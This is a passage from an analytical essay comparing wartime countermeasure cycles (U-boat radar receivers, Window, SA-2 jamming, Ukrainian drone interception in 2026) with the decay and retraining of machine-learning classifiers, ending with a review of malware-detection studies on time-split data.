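The Germans noticed the effect of the 10-centimetre radar long before they understood what was causing it. The US Navy's codebreakers followed the German search for an explanation through decrypted radio messages, and OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence* describes that search step by step.

Hartenstein of U-156 correctly identified the problem almost at once, reporting on 7 March 1943, "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." Other captains reported night attacks by aircraft "without radar" because their Metox receivers, which could not pick up the new wavelength, had stayed silent. The reports that should have exposed the problem therefore contained the receivers' error. Similarly, when a company labels new examples with the model it is trying to correct, the labels can contain the model's errors.

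The German technical staff first thought that Metox was picking up the signals but turning them into sounds too high to hear, so they added a visual indicator called the "Magic Eye". By coincidence, some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using signals that did produce such sounds, and the indicator detected them. This success apparently convinced the Germans for up to two months that they had solved the problem, while losses in the Atlantic continued.

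The Germans then suspected that Allied aircraft were detecting infrared radiation, because some crews had seen a dull red glow on attacking planes. They spent the summer testing infrared detectors and covering U-boats with special paint. According to McCue, the British learned of this suspicion and planted false evidence to support it, and the paint made the U-boats easier to detect by radar.

The Germans also suspected that aircraft were homing in on radio waves from Metox itself. They had known about these emissions from the start but had dismissed them as unimportant. Now tests showed that the emissions were strong, and a British prisoner falsely claimed that aircraft could follow them from great distances. The Allies had considered the method and abandoned it as impractical. In mid-August the German command banned Metox and told captains to lock up an essential part of each set. In November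 it also banned the replacement, which gave off much less radiation but, like Metox, could not pick up 10-centimetre radar.

In March the German air force recovered a British 10-centimetre radar at Rotterdam, and its scientists soon worked out how the set operated. The submarine command did not recognize the threat until September, a delay that Sternhell and Thorndike call "unexplained" in *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*. McCue quotes two other wartime researchers who blamed a "criminal lack of liaison" between the air and naval technical staffs.

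Naxos, the first suitable receiver, worked poorly. A U-boat's crew had to mount its fragile antenna each time the boat surfaced and take it down before diving. Its range was so short that OP-20-G judged it almost useless until a better antenna arrived in February 1944. Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April 1944, 14 months after the new radar entered service. The Germans spent about half of that time diagnosing the problem and about half developing a receiver that worked.

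### Overestimating a countermeasure

The Allies sometimes made the opposite mistake and believed that the enemy had countered a device that still worked. In August 1941, aircraft without radar were sighting more U-boats than aircraft with it, and some officers suspected that the Germans were detecting the radar. Britain's Coastal Command tested this by having aircraft off Brest switch their radar off in alternate weeks. The aircraft made 3 contacts in 528 flying hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. The numbers are small, but they were no reason to stop using radar, and intelligence later confirmed that the Germans had no receivers at the time.

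When word of Naxos reached the Allies in December 1943, several squadrons turned their radar off without such a test. Sternhell and Thorndike later estimated the effect of Naxos on night patrols over the bay. On the basis of earlier months, the aircraft should have made 149 contacts between October 1943 and January 1944. They sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable U-boats appeared on radar but dived before the crew saw them. Naxos had therefore reduced sightings by at most 69%. Over all areas, by day and night, the reduction was perhaps 25 to 50%. Radar still searched several times as much area per hour as human eyes did, so the squadrons that switched it off lost far more sightings than Naxos could have prevented.

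Metox may have reduced sightings less directly than it seemed to, mainly by changing how U-boat crews behaved. In the Trinidad area, aircraft with radar still searched almost twice as effectively as those without it between August 1942 and January 1943, at 241 square miles per hour against 127. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that searchlights had frightened U-boat crews in the Bay of Biscay into surfacing by day, when aircraft could see them more easily. Metox may have given the crews the confidence to surface at night again.

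### The price of hiding

McCue found that staying submerged was the Germans' best answer to air search. It required no new equipment, but it made crossings much slower. Sternhell and Thorndike calculated the effect for a 300-mile crossing. A U-boat that spent half its time on the surface took 42 hours, 21 of them surfaced. A U-boat that surfaced for only a tenth of the time took 125 hours, about three times as long, and still spent 13 hours on the surface, which reduced the dangerous part of the crossing by about 40%.

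McCue built a model of the whole Atlantic campaign to see how such choices affected the number of merchant ships that U-boats sank, the outcome both sides ultimately cared about. The model follows U-boats as they cross the bay, attack ships, return to port and wait for repairs.

| Simulated policy, January 1942 to January 1944 | Merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| Maximum submergence throughout | 1,568 |
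| Policies the Germans actually followed | 1,707 |
| Naxos six months earlier | 1,714 |
| Medium submergence throughout | 1,792 |
| Crossing on the surface throughout | 1,822 |

U-boats would have sunk the fewest ships under the policy that best protected them in the bay, because they would have spent so much of their time travelling to and from the Atlantic. Air patrols therefore protected shipping even when they found no U-boats. Similarly, a fraud model may prevent a good deal of fraud that it cannot detect if avoiding detection takes up much of the fraudsters' time.

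The model also suggests that the Germans lost little by diagnosing the radar so late. In the model, introducing Naxos in April 1943 instead of October results in only seven more ships sunk. That difference is too small to take literally, since the model's total for the policies the Germans actually followed is 57 above the historical one. But a weak receiver could not have made much difference in a campaign that depended more on refuelling at sea and on repairs. U-boats that returned to France often waited months for a place in the repair yards, so surviving the trip home did not put them back in action quickly. Shortening an update cycle similarly helps little if the update hardly works.

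### The fallacy of the second-to-last move

The physicist Herbert York described a "fallacy of the last move" in arms races, the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage, as if the other side would never respond. McCue describes a related mistake, the "fallacy of the second-to-last move", which is to conclude that a weapon is not worth building because the other side will respond.

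The contest in the bay is McCue's counterexample. Anyone with a suitable receiver could detect the 10-centimetre radar, but the Germans first had to realize that the radar existed, argue about what it was and develop the receiver. Air patrols sank 44 submarines in the bay from January 1942 to January 1944, 27 of them between February and July 1943. The new radar was one reason, but aircraft were also flying more hours and using better depth charges, and Dönitz had ordered his crews to stay on the surface and fight. Still, a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. By McCue's estimate, the patrols used about 78,000 hours of labour for each U-boat they sank, while building one took at least 250,000.

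A defence that opponents can defeat is therefore worth releasing if it prevents enough harm before they do so. For a machine-learning model, the decision should also account for the work of testing and releasing each version, and the risk that it will break something. A team that releases a series of short-lived fixes repeats this work and takes this risk every time.

McCue also warns against the "solitaire fallacy" of treating an opponent as if it were a natural phenomenon, or mistaking adversarial drift for ordinary drift. For example, US officials put up a radar balloon near the Mexican border to catch aircraft carrying drugs. It caught none, because smugglers had switched to ground vehicles and freight containers. A critic took this as proof that the balloon had failed. McCue replies that the balloon may have hurt the smugglers by making them give up the transport they preferred. A count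 of aircraft caught could not show this, but an estimate of the quantity of drugs arriving might have.

### Window and the cost of revealing a countermeasure

Some countermeasures are so simple that the enemy can copy them after seeing them used once. The best-known example is Window, the British name for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped in bundles. The strips reflected radar waves and filled German screens with false echoes. Britain had Window ready in 1942 but held it back for more than a year, mainly for fear that German bombers would use it against British radar. German engineers had developed the same thing independently, and their leaders held it back for the same reason. Because both sides already had the idea, the decision to use it depended on which side would gain more once both did. By mid-1943 Britain was sending far more bombers than it faced.

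British bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. They lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. Losses rose to about 4% in the fourth major raid on Hamburg, on 2 August, though a violent storm contributed. On 23 August, nearly 8% of the bombers sent to Berlin did not return. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip, so the comparison exaggerates how far the German defences had recovered, but they were clearly working again within about a month.

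The Germans first responded by changing tactics. Window had confused the radars that guided each night fighter to a single bomber, so they sent fighters to wherever the bombers were concentrated and let pilots look for targets by the light of fires and searchlights. New equipment took longer. Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, notes that the defenders learned to use wavelengths the Window strips did not cover. They also used fighters that could stay in the air long enough for the strips to disperse.

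Both bombers and antisubmarine aircraft could use the Allies' 10-centimetre radar. Some argued for giving it to the antisubmarine aircraft first, partly because a bomber was more likely to crash where the Germans could recover the set. They lost the argument, and the German air force found the radar at Rotterdam almost immediately. Only poor communication between the German services kept this from harming the Allied search for U-boats at once. In January 1944 the Germans recovered a 3-centimetre radar from a bomber that crashed in Berlin, and they started developing a naval receiver for it before the Allies had made much use of that wavelength against U-boats. A team that uses the same detection method in several products runs the same risk, since an opponent who learns the method from one product can evade it in all of them.

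### Missiles and jamming over North Vietnam

On 24 July 1965, a Soviet-designed, radar-guided missile that NATO called the SA-2 shot down a US Air Force fighter west of Hanoi. *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel* (Barker, 1994) points out that the Soviet Union had shown the missile in a Moscow parade in 1957, but the American commanders in the region were still not ready to counter it.

A ground radar called Fan Song tracked both the aircraft and the missile. A computer used the two tracks to calculate where they would meet, and a transmitter steered the missile by radio. In 1965, aircraft with the right receivers could pick up two useful warnings. Operators doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and the steering signal began no later than four seconds after launch. The pilot could escape with a dive or turn too sharp for the missile to follow.

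The missile was also ineffective below about 3,000 feet, so the Americans tried flying low. On 27 July they attacked two missile sites at between 50 and 100 feet and lost six aircraft, none of them to missiles. Guns shot down four, and a fifth, damaged by gunfire, collided with its escort on the way home. Photographs later suggested that one of the sites was a decoy. From March to the end of 1965, light and medium guns caused 90% of American losses. Counting only the aircraft it hit would have made the missile look unimportant, even though it was forcing pilots down into the guns' range.

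The Air Force then developed the Wild Weasel, a two-seat fighter with equipment for finding missile radars. A Wild Weasel first led a successful attack on a missile site on 22 December, five months after the first loss. The crews had to learn a new way of fighting as well as new instruments. Barker therefore describes the American response as a combined change in equipment, tactics and training, which makes it difficult to credit any one of them with the results.

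The North Vietnamese missile crews also changed their procedures, which did not require a new radar. They began tracking aircraft with other radars and kept Fan Song ready but silent until the target was in range. When Fan Song started transmitting, it used the higher pulse rate from the beginning, so the doubling that had warned pilots of a launch no longer occurred.

Jamming, or drowning out a radar with radio noise, led to a longer series of moves. At first, EB-66 aircraft jammed the radars from a distance. They worked best when they were beyond the attacking planes and in line with them, but the North Vietnamese moved missiles and fighters to drive the EB-66s out of that position. By July 1967 the EB-66s had retreated so far that they could no longer jam the missile radars around Hanoi effectively. Nalty concludes that by 1968 they "did only what the enemy allowed."

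American fighter-bombers had begun carrying their own jammers, in pods under the wings, in late 1966. The Air Force had been testing such pods since 1963. As with the 10-centimetre radar, the replacement was ready in time because its development had begun before the old method failed.

In 1968 the North Vietnamese added an optical sight to Fan Song so operators could track planes by eye. The sight was unaffected by jamming but needed clear weather. It also made possible ambushes in which one site switched on its radar to attract the pilots' attention while another aimed optically and fired from a different direction. In 1972, missile crews began using a radio band that the Americans were jamming less heavily. American officers responded with a transmitter they already had, which was mainly used against fighters' radars.

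The number of missiles fired for each aircraft shot down gives a rough idea of the combined effect. American tallies put it at about 18 in 1965, 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 87 in 1972. The rise is consistent with better countermeasures, but the number also goes up when crews fire more freely, and the two sides disagree about losses. For the raids of December 1972, the United States counts 15 B-52 bombers lost, while Vietnam claims to have shot down 34. If the Vietnamese claims are correct, the missiles were considerably more effective than the American tallies indicate.

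Those raids, on Hanoi and Haiphong, lasted 11 nights. For the first three, the B-52s followed similar routes at similar heights, which gave the North Vietnamese missile crews a chance to learn the plan. North Vietnamese fighters also helped the crews by reporting the bombers' altitude. The United States lost six B-52s on the third night. The planners then varied the routes, heights and timing, and no later night brought as many losses.

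Nalty's main lesson from the war is that an air force must keep measuring whether its countermeasures still work and adjust quickly when they do not. Armed forces now do this through organized reprogramming of their electronic-warfare equipment.

### Limits of the comparison with trained models

None of these radars or receivers learned from examples. When Metox stopped giving warnings, the Germans needed a receiver for a different wavelength, which no amount of new data would have enabled the old set to detect. This resembles the switch from text spam to image spam more than an ordinary retraining, in which the same model learns from new examples. Retraining can also make a model lose its ability to catch an old attack, whereas a new radar didn't reduce what an older one could do.

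Feedback on countermeasures came more slowly and at greater risk than it does online. A spammer can find out within minutes whether a test message arrives, but a U-boat captain risked his boat to test a new receiver, and the crews with the most informative experience often did not survive to report it. In early 1944 the Germans sent out U-406 with one of their best receiver specialists and a full set of experimental equipment to find out what the Allies were using, but the Allies sank it. Opponents who can experiment quickly and at little risk should adapt much faster than the U-boat crews did, and in Ukraine both sides now adapt within weeks.

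The causes of the Allies' success are also hard to separate. In the spring and summer of 1943, the days grew longer, Allied aircraft flew more, small aircraft carriers began hunting in the middle of the Atlantic, and codebreakers were reading many of the U-boats' messages. McCue's seasonal adjustment corrects only for the longer days. The order of events and the German records clearly show that the 10-centimetre radar mattered and that the Germans misdiagnosed it, but they don't show how many of the additional sightings it produced.

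## Weeks-long adaptation in the war in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have come to depend on drones, uncrewed aircraft that are steered remotely or follow a programmed route. Each side jams, shoots down or rams the other's drones, and changes its own as the other gets better at stopping them. Some of these changes take weeks, whereas the Germans needed 14 months to field an effective answer to the Allies' 10-centimetre radar.

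### The six-week average

The most often quoted figure for the pace of adaptation in Ukraine is six weeks. The Canadian Press (2026), in *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn*, gives this as the average time opposing forces take to develop a countermeasure to a new technology, and credits a French parliamentary committee. The committee's analysis is a French Senate report of 7 July 2026, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026).

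In the body of the report, the senators credit the six-week figure to the French armed forces staff and say that about six weeks pass between an innovation's first appearance and either its spread or a countermeasure to it. The summary leaves out the spread and gives six weeks as the average time to a countermeasure. The difference matters because a new antenna might reach most Russian units in six weeks while Ukraine takes six months to counter it. The senators do not explain in either place which innovations the staff counted, or what has to happen before a countermeasure counts as developed.

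The number also predates the Senate report. Marc Le Bouil, the general in charge of French air defence, gave it to members of the lower house on 12 November 2025, again without a source, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 17* (2025). It is probably a well-informed staff estimate that several people have repeated.

Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, told the Canadian Press that software and communications change so fast that what works today may fail in six or eight weeks. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* cites a European Parliament report that puts Ukraine's innovation cycles at three to six months. The two estimates could both be right if Kazocins means changes to an existing drone and the European Parliament means new drone models.

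The six-week cycle matters most to an outside army that adapts more slowly. Exposure is 50% when both sides take six weeks to respond to each other, but it rises to 67% (12/18) for an army that takes 12 weeks to update a model against opponents who adapt in six.

### Changes in height, radio links and cameras

How fast a side can adapt depends on what it has to change. Kazocins describes a Ukrainian system that detected Russian drones by their sound so that crews could shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians began flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. That required a new flight plan but no new parts, so it could in principle have taken a day.

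Other adaptations needed new equipment. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers developed drones connected to the pilot by several kilometres of optical fibre. Le Bouil also told the deputies that Russia had put rear-facing cameras on its Shaheds, the long-range attack drones it uses most, after Ukraine developed drones to chase them.

Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation lost some of its effect in a similar way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* describes new Russian antennas with 16 elements. Such an antenna can combine the signals from its elements to suppress a jammer's signal and keep receiving the satellites. The institute lists the antennas beside two other Russian advantages, short flights to targets near the border and live video links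 that let operators change course, so the antennas' separate effect is unknown. Success rates from before and after the change are missing for all of these cases.

### Jet-powered drones in 2026

Russia's move to jet engines is better documented. Its standard Shahed, the Geran-2, has a propeller and flies at up to about 185 km/h. Ukraine learned to stop it with cheap interceptor drones, which chase and ram attacking drones. A typical interceptor costs around $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said on 3 June that interceptor drones were bringing down roughly half of incoming Shahed-type drones, up from about 10% over the winter. Ukraine's overall interception rate for propeller drones, which includes those stopped by guns, missiles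 and jamming, peaked at around 95% in May.

Beskrestnov estimated that propeller drones would stop making sense for Russia once Ukraine intercepted more than 70 to 80% of them. Russia was already preparing a replacement. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia first used the Geran-4, a jet drone that can reach 500 km/h, in combat in May 2026, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026).

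Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet drones in all of 2025. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives the number as about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said there were more than 2,800 in August, according to the Ukrainian-language news report *Ihnat* (Pervak).

Ukraine's interception rate for all Geran-type drones fell from roughly 92% in June to about 87% in July, according to Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*. Russia's shift from propeller drones to jet drones could explain the drop even if Ukraine got no worse at stopping either kind. Russia launched just under 6,000 drones of all types in June and just under 5,000 in July, and the share with jet engines rose from about 6% to 30%. If Ukraine had stopped 95% of propeller drones and 60% of jets in both months, its overall rate would have fallen from 93% to about 85%, close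 to Quwa's figure. A spam filter's average can drop in the same way when spammers send more of a kind it has always handled badly, and retraining it on the kinds it already catches would not help.

### The recovery, and what the rates count

Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that in late September Kyrylo Budanov, head of the President's Office, said new interceptors were being tested in combat and the main task was mass production. *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026) credits F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile gun teams as well as interceptor drones, so the recovery in interception rates was not due to the new interceptors alone.

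All the rates below come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to show progress. The latest rate, reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), is the highest that covers more than one day.

| Period in 2026 | Rate | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | About 60% | Jet drones shot down | Ihnat, in Pervak |
| Up to 28 September | 57% | Jet drones shot down in large attacks, on average | President Zelensky, in NV |
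| 30 September, 12 hours | 84% | Jet drones shot down or jammed (146 of 174) | Air Force, in NV |
| Late October | Nearly 60% | Geran-4 drones intercepted | General Staff, in Murdoch |
| One week in late November | 77% | Jet drones shot down | General Staff, in Vivdych |

The August rate may be too high. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August*, counted 1,460 intercepted drones of the jet type it calls Shahed-238, which is 52% of Ihnat's 2,800. The ministry may have left out some newer jet models, or the ministry and Ihnat may have used different criteria for a successful interception.

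The 84% was a record for half a day, and news outlets are more likely to report a record than an ordinary day. A week later, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*, still described jet drones as getting through nearly half the time. The October figure covers only one model. The safest comparison, between August and late November, suggests a real improvement from 60% or less to 77%, although a single week could be unusually good.

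The improvement did not reduce the number of jet drones that got past Ukraine's defences, because Russia raised its launches from about 630 a week to about 1,100. Ukraine failed to shoot down about 250 a week in August (40% of 2,800 over the month) and, by Euromaidan Press's count, 255 in the November week. Some of these drones may have crashed or missed, so the figures are not counts of successful strikes. Fraudsters can likewise respond to a better fraud model by making more attempts, and the model's owner could miss this by tracking only the share of fraud it catches.

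The jets also had a downside for Russia, since they are harder to build and total launches fell from nearly 7,500 drones in May to under 5,000 in July. But defending against them was expensive for Ukraine. Its missiles can hit a jet drone much as they hit a cruise missile, as Euromaidan Press explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), but each missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The jets mainly threatened the usefulness of the cheap interceptors that had made the defence affordable, and an interception rate does not include that cost.

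### Six weeks or six months

Ukraine took much longer than six weeks to counter the jet drones. Its first jet interceptor entered service about three months after Russia first used the Geran-4 in May. About six months after that first use, the General Staff reported an interception rate of 77%, still well below the 95% Ukraine had reached against propeller drones.

Unlike the Germans with Metox, Ukraine could tell what had changed, because a drone's speed shows on radar and its engine can survive in the wreckage. One Ukrainian engineer told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's slow introduction of jet-powered drones had given designers warning, and that their prototypes were already fast enough. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Both accounts could be true if engineers saw the threat early but nobody ordered enough interceptors.

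The specification for a fix can also fall behind the threat. A Ukrainian grant programme backed 12 technologies for interceptors that could reach at least 450 km/h. An interceptor that only just met this standard could not chase down a Geran-4 at its top speed of 500 km/h or a Geran-5, which can reach 600 km/h.

Most of the delay seems to have come from producing enough interceptors and organizing crews to use them. A software update avoids much of this because software doesn't have to be manufactured, so the six months are a poor guide to how long a recognition model would take to update. They do show that a countermeasure can exist for months before it protects most of what it is meant to protect. A software fix that reaches only some of the devices in service has the same limitation.

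Harasym and colleagues note that Russia's use of conventional drones had picked up again by October, so Ukraine could not simply move its defences from the old threat to the new one. Restrictions on US satellite services also put Ukraine's recovery at risk, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026), so the defence depended on a supplier's decisions as well as on Russia's tactics.

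### Models that recognize targets

The changes reported with dates and numbers concern engines, radio links and flight paths. Much less is public about the learned models that recognize vehicles or drones in camera images. Both sides have a strong reason to use these models. Le Gleut and colleagues write that jamming near the front is almost total, so drones there need to be increasingly autonomous. A drone that can recognize its target does not need a radio link for the last part of its flight.

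Higher speeds also leave people less time to respond. A drone that radar detects 10 kilometres away arrives in about 195 seconds at 185 km/h and in 72 seconds at 500 km/h. Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that a delay of several dozen seconds can make such a fast target impossible to intercept, and that command systems will have to classify targets automatically.

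Most public claims about these models come from people who make them, buy them or fight against them. Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in June 2026 that a developer had combat-tested an interceptor that automates 95% of the interception cycle, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). That figure measures automation, so an interceptor could reach it and still miss most of its targets. On the Russian side, the Ukrainian interceptor maker Wild Hornets has identified a Geran-4 variant that uses machine vision for targeting, which is evidence that Russia has fitted such a system but not that it works well.

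Published false negative and false positive rates for recognition models in service are scarce. Armies have good reason to keep them secret, since opponents could use a table of errors by target type to learn which disguises work. As a result, no one can tell from public evidence how quickly such models lose accuracy in this war.

The jet drones show how little warning a model's training data might give. The 180 jet drones of 2025 equal about 3% of the 5,635 drones Russia launched in September 2025 alone, by Kyiv Dialogue's count. On 30 September 2026, jet drones made up 174 of the 285 drones in the Air Force's 12-hour count, or 61%. A model trained on the 2025 data would have seen almost no examples of what became the most common type. If it had learned to treat speed as a sign of a cruise missile, it might have recommended firing an expensive missile at every jet drone. No public account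 shows that this happened, but the change in the data was large enough to cause it.

### Decoys

Russia also sends decoy drones to mislead Ukraine's air defences. *Four Years On* (2026), an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, describes attacks that begin with many hundreds of attack drones mixed with decoys such as the Gerbera, which probe and saturate those defences. A decoy exploits false positives, succeeding when the defender treats it as a real threat and fires an interceptor at it. If the defender becomes stricter about what to shoot at, more armed drones may get through.

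The decoys work against the whole defence, including radar operators and gun crews, so their use does not show that they fool a learned model. The use of camouflage and altered shapes does not show this either. If a drone with image recognition flies past a disguised vehicle, an observer can seldom tell whether the disguise misled the model or the drone failed for another reason.

Decoys also make interception rates harder to interpret. Harasym and colleagues chart weekly totals that include decoys among the drones launched and intercepted. Suppose Russia sends 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, and Ukraine shoots down 150 of the 200. The overall rate is 75%, but the rate for armed drones could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If Ukraine used a perfect classifier to ignore every decoy and shot down every armed drone, the overall rate would be only 50%. A developer who chose between models by the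 overall rate would therefore favor the one that wastes interceptors on decoys.

### Battlefield data as training data

War produces the examples needed to correct such models faster than most companies can collect examples for their own. Fedorov said that after each major attack, Ukrainian forces examine the routes drones and missiles took, where they were intercepted and how each type of defence performed, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. DK Unity, which makes interceptor drones, told the Canadian Press that it gets weekly feedback through a partner company in Kyiv that works with more than 100 combat units.

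In these accounts, neither Fedorov nor DK Unity says how often recognition models are retrained. Weekly feedback from soldiers does not imply weekly retraining, because the feedback may lead to a stronger propeller or a different radio just as easily as to new training data. DK Unity was also speaking at an exercise where it hoped to sell to NATO armies.

An armed drone that gets through usually leaves a crater and wreckage that shows its type, whereas a fraudulent payment that a model passes may never be discovered. Labelling missed drones should therefore be quick and fairly accurate. But if no radar or camera followed the drone, there is no track or image to add to the training set. Footage from interceptors has a related bias because it mostly shows targets that somebody had already found. A model trained only on such footage may improve on familiar targets but not on those the defence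 keeps missing.

Drone hardware can also delay the deployment of an improved model. Le Gleut and colleagues list limited computing power, energy use and heat as obstacles to running AI on board, so a retrained model that needs a larger processor may be unusable until the hardware is replaced. Small changes can be much quicker, and Ukrainian soldiers already reprogram drones and print new parts near the front. This shortens the update cycle but leaves less time for testing, even though some armies require new tests after a significant change to a weapon.

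Kazocins warns NATO members against stockpiling Ukraine's best current drones for a future war, and recommends paying instead for a service that keeps developing. A recognition model trained on images from this war would also become outdated in storage, even if nobody attacked it, because the drones and vehicles it had learned to recognize would keep changing.

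## How fast classifiers decay on time-stamped data

The armies in Ukraine keep the error rates of their recognition models secret, but researchers can measure how other classifiers go out of date by training them on older examples and testing them on newer ones. Most of this work concerns malware, because years of time-stamped samples are available. One study applies the same method to jailbreaks.

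Many earlier malware studies split their examples at random rather than by date. A model could then be trained on apps from 2018 and tested on apps from 2015, which is easier than classifying new apps after deployment. Malware comes in families of near-copies, and a model trained on one member of a family tends to recognize the rest. A random split puts members of almost every family into the training data, whereas a deployed model keeps encountering families that did not exist when it was trained.

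### Three rules for a fair test

*TESSERACT* sets three rules for tests on dated examples:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmful and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same dates. If the harmless apps are newer, the model may only learn to tell new apps from old ones.
3. The share of harmful examples in the test must match the share in real use, which is roughly 10% for Android apps.

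The third rule matters because most of these studies report a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful cases that the model flags (1 minus the false negative rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it flags 80 malicious and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 64% and its F1 is 0.71. Among 100 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same model flags 80 malicious and 5 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.86.

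A single F1 score for several years hides when the decline happened. *TESSERACT* therefore calculates F1 for each month and summarizes the results as the area under the performance curve over time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in its first four months has an AUT of (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3, or 0.70. A model that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT. An owner who can update monthly should prefer the first model, and an owner who updates once a year should probably prefer the second, so AUT alone can't settle the choice.

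AUT also gives every month equal weight, regardless of how many apps it contains. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which tests Windows malware detectors on data from five years after their training data, criticizes earlier work for ignoring how many samples each period contains.

### Four years without an update

*TESSERACT* applies its rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. An app counts as malware if at least four antivirus products flag it and as harmless if none do. The paper leaves out apps flagged by one to three products, which probably makes the test easier than real screening.

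The study compares a linear classifier with a neural network. Both use features extracted without running the app, such as the permissions it requests. With a random split, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0.85 and the network 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, the linear classifier had an AUT of 0.50 and the network 0.49.

The linear classifier's AUT was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. Over the four years it missed about 61% of malware in an average month. The deep learning network did better than the linear classifier in the second year but not overall, so switching to it did not remove the need for updates.

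Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97 over ten weeks, though ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear. The Windows detector's score fell at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 portion, so some of the measured decay came from their selection rather than from changes in malware over time.

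### What fresh labels recover

*TESSERACT* then compares three ways to slow the decline. The first is to label every new app each month and retrain. The second, called active learning, is to label only the apps the model is least certain about. The third is to let the model reject uncertain cases, which go into quarantine until a person checks them.

| Method | Apps people must check over 48 months | AUT, linear classifier | AUT, neural network |
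|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Reject uncertain cases, never retrain | 29,391 (linear) or 35,127 (network) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of apps recovered nearly half as much as labelling all of them. An average company can label an estimated 80 apps a day, so those 1,993 labels would take 25 working days spread over four years. Even labelling 25% would fit within that capacity. Rejection took far more checking and achieved less over four years, because the model never learned from the cases it set aside. In the first two years, however, the network with rejection did as well as the network with 25% labelling. Rejection looks like a reasonable stopgap when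 retraining is delayed, but a poor substitute for it.

Choosing better which apps to label can save more work. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports a classifier whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. On apps from 2012 to 2018, a model that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 new labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and the paper's method missed 9%. The paper's method also had a lower false positive rate, 0.48% compared with 0.86%.

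Chen and colleagues' model learns to place apps in a space where malicious apps lie close together, members of the same family lie closer still, and harmless apps lie far away. Each month it predicts a label for every new app and compares the app with its nearest neighbours in the training data. If the neighbours' labels conflict with the prediction, the app is probably something new, and an analyst labels it. Chen and colleagues also kept training the existing model instead of starting from scratch, because new apps made up less than 1% of the training data and had too little influence on a model trained from scratch.

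Much of the improvement came from one episode. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the new model missed, and both it and the best earlier method missed every Mecor sample. The new method immediately selected some of them for labelling, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 by July. The earlier method selected just as many apps for labelling that year but never a Mecor sample, because it classified them as harmless with high confidence. Its F1 stayed low until the end of 2014, so it took more than six months to adapt to Mecor, even though both methods were updated monthly.

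Average accuracy over many malware families can hide a sharp drop on one of them. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), periodically retrained detectors stayed near 98% accuracy on four families, but accuracy on a fifth dropped to 60% mid-year. None of the study's drift measures reliably predicted such drops across families.

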